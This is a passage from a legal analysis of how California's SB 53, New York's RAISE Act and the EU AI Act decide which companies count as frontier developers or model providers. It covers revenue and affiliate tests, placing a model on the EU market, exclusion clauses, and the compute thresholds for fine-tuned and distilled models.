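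The same rule applies when revenue falls. A lab whose revenue drops to $400 million in 2027 remains large, and keeps the heavier duties, until 1 January 2028. The test does not use "annualised" revenue, a popular measure that multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve.

### Minority backers and common owners

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known AI labs with large minority investors. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company, while the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation, rather than Microsoft, therefore controls OpenAI in the usual sense of the word. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had reached a similar view under UK merger law in March 2025, when it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's policies but had not acquired de facto control.

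Anthropic's two largest technology backers have weaker formal rights. According to court filings made public in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights and no board seat. Amazon's filings describe its holding as convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock. Holders of non-voting shares can't elect directors, so neither company controls Anthropic on those terms, although later investments may have changed them. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, but that dependence would matter for control only if a supply contract gave them a say in how Anthropic is run.

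OpenAI and Anthropic each earned billions of dollars in 2025, so they are large frontier developers regardless of who controls them. Control could decide the status of a younger lab with the same kind of backer but little revenue. If a technology company controlled that lab, the company's revenue would make the lab a large frontier developer.

Companies controlled by the same person are also affiliates. Suppose an entrepreneur owns 80% of a lab with revenue of $20 million and 55% of a shipping company with revenue of $900 million. She controls both, so the lab's total includes both companies' revenue. At $920 million, the lab is large, even if the two companies have never done business with each other. If she sold most of her shipping shares and left that company's board, the lab's total would fall to $20 million.

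New York counts individuals as persons, so the entrepreneur is an affiliate of her lab, although her salary and dividends are probably not "gross revenues". Whether she is also an affiliate in California is less certain, but this hardly affects the result, because the definition requires only that the two companies be under common control.

Other California statutes define affiliates more narrowly. The general corporate-law definition, in Justia's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2011), covers only corporations, and the one in Public.Law's *CA Fin Code Section 31032* leaves out natural persons. Even under those definitions, the lab and the shipping company would be affiliates if both were corporations, but the entrepreneur would not be.

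For example, before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk controlled both companies, so they were affiliates. Tesla is harder to classify because he has owned well under half of its shares. A Delaware judge found in 2024 that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, controlled Tesla at least for the purpose of his own pay award. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025 without deciding whether he controlled the company. xAI's status did not depend on SpaceX or Tesla, because its group already included the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million.

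### From $100 million to $500 million

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law had no revenue test. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics objected that a threshold nobody could update would eventually catch routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. Newsom similarly argued in his veto message that smaller and specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones.

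As of 8 July 2025, SB 53 used compute alone, applying to any "large developer", meaning a person who had trained, or initiated the training of, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. The same amendments removed a finding that the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers.

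The bill reached its final form in September. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the rise from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments also created the two tiers. The July version applied only to large developers, so a developer below the revenue threshold would have had no duties. The September version gave everyone who trained a frontier model at least the basic duties.

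The change therefore added duties for some companies and reduced them for others. A lab with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue went from no duties to the basic ones, while a lab with $300 million in revenue went from the full set to the basic ones.

New York originally measured a developer's size by its spending. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the June 2025 bill, which applied to a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so anyone who paid for one met the spending test. The total mattered mainly for companies that made frontier models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

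IBM and Meta argued that the New York bill would burden small developers. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, Assemblyman Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, replied that it would cover only the very largest companies, those spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

The March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the change as narrowing the class of large developers. The new test does leave out a lab that has spent $300 million on compute but has no sales or rich affiliates. But it can also cover a rich company that trains a frontier model cheaply, and falling costs will make that more common. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a 10^26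 FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Under the old test, a run at that price would not have counted, however large the company.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan House draft match California's language.

### Whether revenue is the right measure

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because of the size test. In its letter to the committee, it praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models and thought should not face unnecessary burdens. The first reason is weak for a company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, since that company can clearly build a powerful model. The second is stronger, because writing a framework, reviewing it each year and summarising risk assessments every quarter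 costs a lab with $20 million in revenue a far larger share of that revenue than it costs a lab with $20 billion.

Revenue is also easy to verify because companies already record it, auditors check it, and a billion dollars of sales is hard to hide. Spending on compute is harder to verify, especially when a company owns its chips and uses them for many projects.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, opposed the size test in a joint letter. They argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk and that a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large company's. CCIA later repeated this argument in its comments on New York's bill. The trade groups also represent big technology companies, which would have heavier duties than smaller rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

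The joint letter's example is poorly chosen, though. It cites DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models matched much more expensive American ones. Outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek's V3 model at a few times 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 would miss that model whatever DeepSeek's revenue, so the example is an argument against the compute threshold. The letter also describes the bill as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, although the September text already gave smaller frontier developers the basic duties.

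The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto objected more broadly to generic developer-level thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) called them "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The group worried that such thresholds would miss small but influential developers and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

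Under SB 53, a bank with $30 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a frontier model. But the revenue test can still miss well-funded labs with little revenue. Suppose a lab raises $4 billion, trains a model with 5×10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. If it has $15 million in revenue and no high-revenue affiliates, it doesn't have to have a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's June 2025 bill would have covered such a lab once it had spent more than $100 million on compute for the model.

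Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is one lab with this kind of funding. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It has not disclosed training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it may not be a frontier developer.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal could have covered such labs because it would have applied to companies with either revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. California adopted the revenue figure, later raised it to $500 million, and left out the spending test. Adding a spending test would bring back the difficulty of measuring a company's spending, but a threshold as high as $1 billion would make most of the accounting disputes irrelevant.

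## The EU test: the company that places the model on the market

The EU test depends instead on a company's role in developing a model and in bringing that model to the EU market.

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is a provider if it develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". This applies even if the model is free. Individuals and public authorities can also be providers, so a government laboratory that sells a model may be a provider in the EU while falling outside New York's law.

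The definition is slightly ambiguous. It could be read as applying the market condition only to commissioned models, so that anyone who develops a model is a provider from the start. That reading would change little, because Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever the providers are based. That wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act marked up with the July 2026 amendments.

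### Commissioned models, repositories and consortia

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company as the provider if it has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market.

In California and New York, the bank that hired a specialist firm to train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP is probably a frontier developer, and so is the specialist. In the EU, if the bank sells the model under its own name, the bank alone is the provider, even though the specialist did all the training. The bank then has to document the model's architecture, training and energy use, so it needs a contract that requires the specialist to provide that information.

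It can be hard to tell a commissioned model from a purchased one, because the guidelines don't explain how to decide whether the developer worked on the client's behalf. A court would probably consider who ordered the training run, who paid for it and who owns the weights. If the specialist had trained the model for itself and then sold a copy to the bank in Frankfurt, the specialist would be the provider, because it would have been the first to supply the model in the EU.

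A developer that uploads its model to an online repository such as Hugging Face is the model's provider, and the company that hosts the repository is not. The Act's importer and distributor categories cover only companies that deal in AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that may be built on a model. A Spanish company that resells an American lab's model is therefore neither an importer nor a distributor of the model. Even if the reseller put its own brand on the model, the lab would normally remain the provider, because the reseller would not have developed the model or had it developed.

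When a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be, depending on the facts. The EU threshold for systemic risk applies to the model's total compute, whoever supplied it. The two labs that each contributed 6×10^25 FLOP to one model therefore could not avoid it by arguing, as each could in California, that they fell short individually. Their total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP is twelve times the EU threshold, so once the model is on the EU market, the consortium or its coordinator has the full set of duties. A coordinator with a small office and no control over its partners' data centres would struggle to carry out these duties.

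### What counts as placing a model on the market

A company places a model on the market when it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission gives nine examples, which include:

- offering the model through a software library, a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model;
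- uploading it to a public repository for download;
- delivering a physical copy, or copying the model onto a customer's own computers;
- building it into a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store;
- using it inside the company, where the process is essential to something the company provides to outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

Free downloads count if they are part of a commercial activity, such as when a company gives away a model to attract customers. A university that publishes a model purely for research can argue that this is not a commercial activity. The Commission seems sympathetic to that view. When it set 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, it disregarded several smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

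Internal use is on the list even though nobody outside the company receives the model. If the bank never sells its commissioned model but uses it to decide loan applications from people in the EU, it has placed the model on the market and is the provider. Using the model only to summarise the bank's own meetings would probably not count. The specialist might then be the provider, since it copied the model onto a customer's computers. But it could argue that it was working on the bank's behalf and supplied nothing under its own name. If that is right, the model would have no provider.

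It is unclear how far "essential" extends. If a lab's engineers use an unreleased model to write some of the code for a chatbot sold in the EU, the lab can argue that the model is not essential to the service, because the chatbot can run without it. That argument is much weaker if the unreleased model checks every answer before the user sees it. A court might also reject the idea that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, because the Act defines making a model available as a "supply", and a company does not ordinarily supply things to itself.

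A model enters the EU market only once, when it is first supplied there. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and including the provider's later work, such as fine-tuning. Suppose a lab first sold a model in the EU in June 2025 and released a version with more reinforcement learning in October 2026. The Commission would treat both versions as the same model, so the lab would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a model from a new pre-training run, the lab would have to comply from its release.

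Under this rule, a lab that launches a model in the EU and later sells the weights and all its rights to a rival seems to remain the provider, even though it no longer controls the model, because the rival did not develop the model and was not the first to supply it. The guidelines have no example of such a sale. In California, a seller similarly remains the frontier developer.

### Models that reach the EU through another company

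Many models reach European users inside another company's product. Suppose an American lab trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and licenses it to a software firm, which builds it into a legal-research tool.

If the software firm is in Amsterdam, the lab has supplied the model in the EU and becomes the model's provider, even before the tool goes on sale. The software firm may be the provider of the tool, which is an AI system and falls under separate rules, but not of the model. An integrator that retrains the model could become the provider of the modified version, normally only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

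If the software firm is in Toronto and sells the tool only in Canada, nobody has placed the model on the EU market. Once the firm sells the tool to law firms in Dublin, the guidelines treat the model as being on the EU market too. The lab is then the provider, although it has done nothing new and may not know about the sale. However, if the lab has excluded distribution and use in the EU in a "clear and unequivocal way", the Toronto firm becomes the provider of the model as well as the tool.

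The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. Without this rule, a lab could avoid the Act by making its first sale to a customer outside Europe. But the rule fits the definition of a provider poorly. In the first outcome, the lab is the provider because its customer made a sale, and in the second, the customer is the provider of a model that it neither developed nor had someone else develop. A company could reasonably contest the rule in court, although the court might still prefer the Commission's reading because the alternative leaves models in Europe without a provider.

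### How an exclusion clause shifts the duty

The exclusion can move heavy duties onto a company that cannot easily perform them. The lab's model was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the Toronto firm has the full set of duties, including documenting the training and protecting the weights. If the firm uses the model only through the lab's API, it doesn't have the weights and cannot inspect the training data. It has probably also broken its licence. Its realistic choices are to stop selling in the EU or to persuade the lab to lift the exclusion and become the provider.

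A clause excluding EU use is an easy way for a lab to protect itself against a customer's decision to sell in Europe. The guidelines do not prescribe a form for the exclusion, so a licence term could be enough, while a sentence in a model card is less certain. The lab's conduct probably matters too, since the exclusion is hardly unequivocal if its contracts forbid EU use while its sales staff help customers launch there.

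*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the condition as an explicit exclusion of EU use. The guidelines also require the exclusion to cover integration into products meant for the EU market. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models withhold the licence from individuals and companies based in the EU, but let end users there use products that contain the models. A Canadian company could therefore build Llama 4 into a product and sell it in the EU with Meta's permission, so Meta would remain the provider under the guidelines.

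A licence that forbids EU use is also incompatible with the Act's open-source exemptions, which require a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. An integrator that becomes the provider of a model whose weights were published with that restriction probably cannot rely on the exemptions. It would need to write the technical documentation itself, even for a model well below the systemic-risk threshold.

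If the lab uploads its weights to a repository that people in the EU can use freely, the upload may itself place the model on the EU market. The exclusion rule concerns supply to a company outside the EU, so it is uncertain whether a licence term would protect a lab that lets people in the EU download the weights.

The guidelines may not cover some longer supply chains. Suppose the lab has excluded the EU, the Toronto firm builds the model into its tool and sells the tool only in Canada, and a French company buys it there and brings it to the EU. Under the guidelines, the provider is the company that both integrates the model and places the resulting system on the EU market. Neither the Toronto firm nor the French company has done both. If the Toronto firm knew its tool was going to the EU, the Commission could argue that the firm is responsible. If it didn't know, the model may have no provider.

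### Representatives for providers outside the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company in the EU that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. The European Commission's web page about its guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, confirms that a representative can submit documents to the AI Office, including notifications and reports of serious incidents.

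The authorised representative does not become the provider. Under Article 54, it must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market. If it considers that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. A lab's Irish subsidiary could take on this role, since the definition does not require independence from the provider.

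A lab outside the EU must appoint a representative before its model is placed on the EU market, so it has to consider that market before it knows whether any customer will sell there. If the American lab had neither excluded the EU nor appointed a representative, it would be in breach from the day the Toronto firm's tool reached Dublin.

### Training without release

A lab that trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research is a frontier developer in California and New York. In the EU, the lab is not a provider of a general-purpose AI model, however capable the model is, because the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release.

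The table applies the tests to five cases, assuming that each model has the connection to New York that its law requires.

| Case | Frontier developer in California and New York | Provider in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **A lab trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and uses it only for research** | The lab | Nobody |
| **A lab trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and sells it in all three places** | Nobody | The lab |
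| **A client commissions a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and sells it in all three places under its own name** | The specialist, and probably the client | The client |
| **A lab licenses a model with 2×10^26 FLOP to a Canadian firm, whose product reaches the EU** | The lab | The lab |
| **The same, but the lab has clearly excluded the EU** | The lab | The Canadian firm |

The EU's duties can still begin before release. The European Commission expects a company to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the company should notify the Commission within two weeks. This fits awkwardly with the definition of a provider, which does not cover a company until it releases something.

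The best explanation is that the duty depends on planning to release the model in the EU. The Commission described what it expected of companies training models in August 2025 "with a view to placing the model on the market". A lab that plans to sell only in the United States would then have nothing to notify. If it later decided to launch in Europe, the two weeks to notify would presumably start with that decision, although the guidelines do not cover a change of plan.

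### The guidelines' legal standing and the 2026 amendments

The guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that relied on them in good faith would have a strong argument against a fine if the Court later read the Act differently. A ruling may take years, since the Commission gained its power to fine providers only in August 2026.

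*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" unchanged. Its only changes to Article 3 were to revise the definition of "safety component" and to add definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines themselves. The download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. One passage is now out of date because the Omnibus removed the power it describes to approve codes of practice through an implementing act. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when practical experience, market developments or court rulings make this necessary, and that it may amend or withdraw them.

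## Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies adapt an existing model, called the base model, instead of training a large one from scratch. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the methods by how deeply they change the original. The lightest are writing better prompts and adjusting a setting such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Retrieval goes a little further by supplying the model with the company's own documents when it answers. Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The deepest change is distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one.

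Fine-tuning and distillation involve training, so they are the methods most likely to give an adapting company the duties of a developer.

### The EU's one-third line

No article of the EU AI Act specifies when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider, the company responsible for a model on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages without binding force) acknowledges that modifying a model can produce a new one.

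The European Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines. In its view, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

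Companies can't easily tell whether a change is significant, so the Commission added an indicative measure. The modifier is considered the provider if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. For a base model trained with 6×10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 2×10^26. At the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, reaching that would take 100,000 chips about 47 days, which hardly anyone except a leading lab could manage. For a base model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24, which a well-funded start-up could reach with 1,000 H100s in just over three weeks.

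Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. A lab could use reinforcement learning to double its own model's training compute, and the Commission would still consider it the same model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, a word fragment the model processes. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9×10^23 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 9×10^25 for one with a trillion. Fine-tuning on the same additional trillion tokens takes 6×10^22 FLOP for the smaller model and 6×10^24 for the larger. A fixed threshold between those two figures would cover only the company that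 modified the larger model. Under the relative threshold, a company modifying either model becomes a provider once it fine-tunes it on more than 5 trillion tokens.

That explains why the threshold is a fraction, but not why the fraction is a third. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model's properties enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. It also expects the modification to use a significant amount of data, which matters for the copyright duties, and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. These expectations are plausible, but the Commission cites no experiment showing that a model changes significantly at a third rather than at a fifth or a half.

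The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. In its FAQ, it likewise expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### When the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

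The two thresholds can be very far apart. With a base model trained on 6×10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to 2×10^26 FLOP before crossing its threshold, while one that doesn't can use only 3.3×10^24, a sixtieth as much. Two companies could each fine-tune that base with 10^25 FLOP, produce identical models, and have different duties. The one that knows the base's compute is far below its threshold and has no duties as a provider. The other is at three times its threshold, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

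A base model's developer can therefore affect its customers' legal status by disclosing or withholding the model's training compute. The EU AI Act requires the developer to record this figure in documentation that the AI Office can request, but doesn't require it to give the figure to downstream companies. The developer must give them the number of parameters, which is one of the two inputs to the formula for estimating training compute.

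A company that modifies a model has good reason to estimate the base model's training compute. The Commission accepts any method if the company believes that the result is accurate to within 30%. With an estimate of 6×10^26 FLOP, the actual figure could be between 4.2×10^26 and 7.8×10^26, and the line, at a third of that, between 1.4×10^26 and 2.6×10^26. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP for its modification doesn't need that precision. Even if the base model had taken only a tenth of the estimated compute, the company would still be below the line, which would be 2×10^25. The guidelines don't provide for such rough lower bounds, but it would be strange to apply the fixed line to a company that can show it used less than a third of the base model's actual compute.

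artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes an earlier draft, in which the ordinary line was fixed for everyone at about 3×10^21 FLOP. Eight H100 chips could reach that in nine days, so the draft would have covered many small companies. The final text kept a fixed line only as the fallback, about ten times higher.

### Repeated modifications and models near the systemic-risk threshold

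Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether a company must add up its modifications over time. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 6×10^26 FLOP base model four times, using 6×10^25 FLOP each time and starting from its own latest version. No single round reaches the 2×10^26 threshold, but the total is 2.4×10^26. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, and that seems the safer reading, because otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by working in stages.

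Adding up the compute is harder to justify when a different company carries out each stage. If three firms modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute that went into the version it received, the final model has taken about 2.2 times the compute of the original. None of the firms has crossed the one-third threshold, so none is a provider, even though the final model may have little in common with the one the original provider documented.

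A similar gap exists just below the threshold for systemic risk. A company assessing whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to include the compute behind any existing weights it started from. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modifier stays just under the one-third line, which is about 2.7×10^24 here, and the original provider's model remains below 10^25, so no company would clearly have the systemic-risk duties. This can happen only with base models between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still decide that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third line is only an indication.

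### Fine-tuning through the original developer's interface

A company can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. For example, a hospital might upload 50,000 anonymised records to a lab's fine-tuning service. The lab trains the model on its own computers and stores the new weights, and the hospital sends its questions to the adapted model through the lab's API.

The European Commission would decide case by case whether the lab or the hospital is the modifier in such an arrangement, and it considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. The lab controls the weights here, which suggests that it is the modifier. It would then have to keep its documentation up to date for a version of its own model trained on data it did not choose. The hospital could still count as the modifier, since it selected the data and decided what the model should learn. The argument for treating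 the hospital as the modifier would be much stronger if it could download the adapted weights and run them itself.

### What a modifier owes in the EU

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has duties only for what it changed. Its technical documentation must cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary must cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative.

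The open-source exemptions that apply to a base model may not cover a modified version. Open-source licences generally let a company sell its own version of a model under closed terms. That version is then not open-source, so the company must write the documentation that the original provider could skip.

The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the modified model is then presumed to have it too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. It can hardly limit its risk assessment to the modification, because a dangerous ability may come from the base and the new training together. The original provider keeps its duties for the model it released, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

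It is unclear who must document a modification below the one-third threshold, because neither the EU AI Act nor the guidelines address the question. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider is responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The firm points out that fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks, so the Act's transparency rules would lose much of their value if nobody documented it.

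Orrick's reading is hard to apply, because the Act does not require a modifier to tell the original provider anything. The Commission also says that different considerations apply once another company modifies a model, so a provider could reasonably deny that its duties extend to the modified version. Orrick advises providers to address this in the licence, which could, for example, require customers to report their modifications and allow audits, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, and make customers pay any fines they cause. A provider that relies on the open-source exemptions is much less able to impose such terms, because its licence has to let anyone modify the model freely.

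Orrick also suggests that a modifier may become the provider even below the threshold if it sells the model under its own name or trademark. The Blue Guide offers some support, since EU product law often treats a company that puts its brand on a product as the manufacturer. But the Commission has said that a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change, so a company that added a little training and a new logo would have a good argument that it isn't the provider.

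### Two readings of the compute count in California and New York

The state laws have no special test for companies that modify a model. Such a company is a frontier developer if it meets the ordinary definition, and whether it does depends on whose compute counts toward the threshold.

Suppose one firm trains a foundation model with 9×10^25 FLOP and releases the weights. An unrelated firm then adds 2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells the result in California and New York. Training the modified model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP in total, which exceeds the states' threshold of 10^26, but neither firm crossed it alone.

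On one reading, the first firm's compute counts toward the second firm's total, which makes the second firm the frontier developer. Under SB 53, the compute for a model includes "the original training run" and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Those words don't require the developer to have done the original run or made the preceding model. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to this count for the amount of compute that a person must have used. The reading is also supported by the fact that the second firm trained the model into its final form, and it leaves no frontier model without a developer. SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally supports it too.

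On the other reading, a firm must use 10^26 operations itself to be a frontier developer, because the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. The second firm used 2×10^25. The modified model would be a frontier model, by its total compute, but nobody would be its frontier developer. The counting rule would still stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

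Counting only the modifier's own compute fits the definition better, and the results of the alternative are hard to accept. If the base model's compute also counts, anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer, however little training they add. A bank with $30 billion in revenue could spend a few hours fine-tuning an open model of 3×10^26 FLOP on its own customer letters and become a large frontier developer that must publish a safety framework. A court could try to limit this through the word "material" in the phrase "other material modifications", but the definition sets no numerical threshold for that word and lists fine-tuning without qualification.

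The findings at the start of SB 53 also support the own-compute reading. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, while accepting that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may be needed then. The legislature therefore seems more likely to have intended a gap than a rule covering every company that fine-tunes a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's view that companies which merely build on others' models are not frontier developers in New York also fits the own-compute reading better.

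The two readings give the same answer when a modifier uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself. For example, a firm that adds 1.2×10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 5×10^25 is a frontier developer either way. The readings differ for the lab described earlier, which bought a half-trained model from a failing rival and finished it with 6×10^25 FLOP. That lab is a frontier developer only if the rival's 7×10^25 FLOP counts toward its total.

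### Who must report a "substantially modified version"

Both state laws require a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This duty falls only on companies that are already frontier developers. If the bank is not one, it does not have to produce a report for its fine-tuned model, however much the fine-tuning changed it.

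The wording can still cover some modifications of other companies' models, because the "existing frontier model" doesn't have to be the developer's own. Suppose a lab that has trained its own frontier model substantially modifies a competitor's open frontier model and sells the result. Read literally, the wording requires the lab to publish a transparency report for that version too, even if the modification used far less than 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that had never trained a frontier model would have no such duty for the same modification.

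Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "substantially modified". Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and must then follow that explanation. They could use a compute measure, a change in test scores or a list of dangerous capabilities. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish any criterion, so a court or, in New York, the regulator would have to decide what the term means for them.

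The original developer of an open model also has some responsibility for what others do with it. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risk from deployment. A large frontier developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider in its risk assessment that someone may remove the model's safety training. Its responsibility goes no further than that, so it doesn't have to publish a report for each version others make, and it may never hear about an incident involving one of them.

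### The rules that California and New York gave up

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer itself if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the modified version would have counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of severe harm. Some company would therefore have been responsible for every modified version, but developers of open models objected to answering for versions they could not control.

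SB 1047 set a fixed compute line of 3×10^25 FLOP. That was about 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, close to the EU's one-third, but only 5% for a base model trained with 6×10^26 FLOP. The cost condition would have mattered more over time. A cost projection by the Center for a New American Security implies that the price of 3×10^25 FLOP would fall from about $46 million in 2024 to about $9 million by 2029, when a company could have crossed the compute line without meeting the cost condition.

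The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set no threshold for fine-tuning but did set one for distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. This addressed a weakness in compute thresholds, because a distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability after far less training.

The clause would have covered few companies, though. A start-up would have had to make 17 distilled models at $6 million each to meet the bill's $100 million spending test. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause.

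Under the current state laws, only the compute used to train a distilled model itself counts toward the threshold, since making a new, smaller model is not naturally a modification of the larger one. The EU also excludes the compute that trained the larger model, but for the systemic-risk threshold it counts the compute used to generate training data with that model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate text with a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, and 8×10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on that text, the smaller model's EU total is 9×10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold for the EU's systemic-risk presumption and far below the states' threshold.

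The table applies the fine-tuning tests to six cases, each involving two unrelated companies. It assumes that the modifier knows the base model's compute, sells in California, New York and the EU, and spends more than $10 million whenever it uses at least 3×10^25 FLOP.

| Base model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | EU provider? | State developer, inheriting the total? | State developer, own compute only? | SB 1047 developer? |
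|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2×10^24** | 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| **9×10^25** | 2×10^25 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **3×10^26** | 10^25 | No | Yes | No | No |
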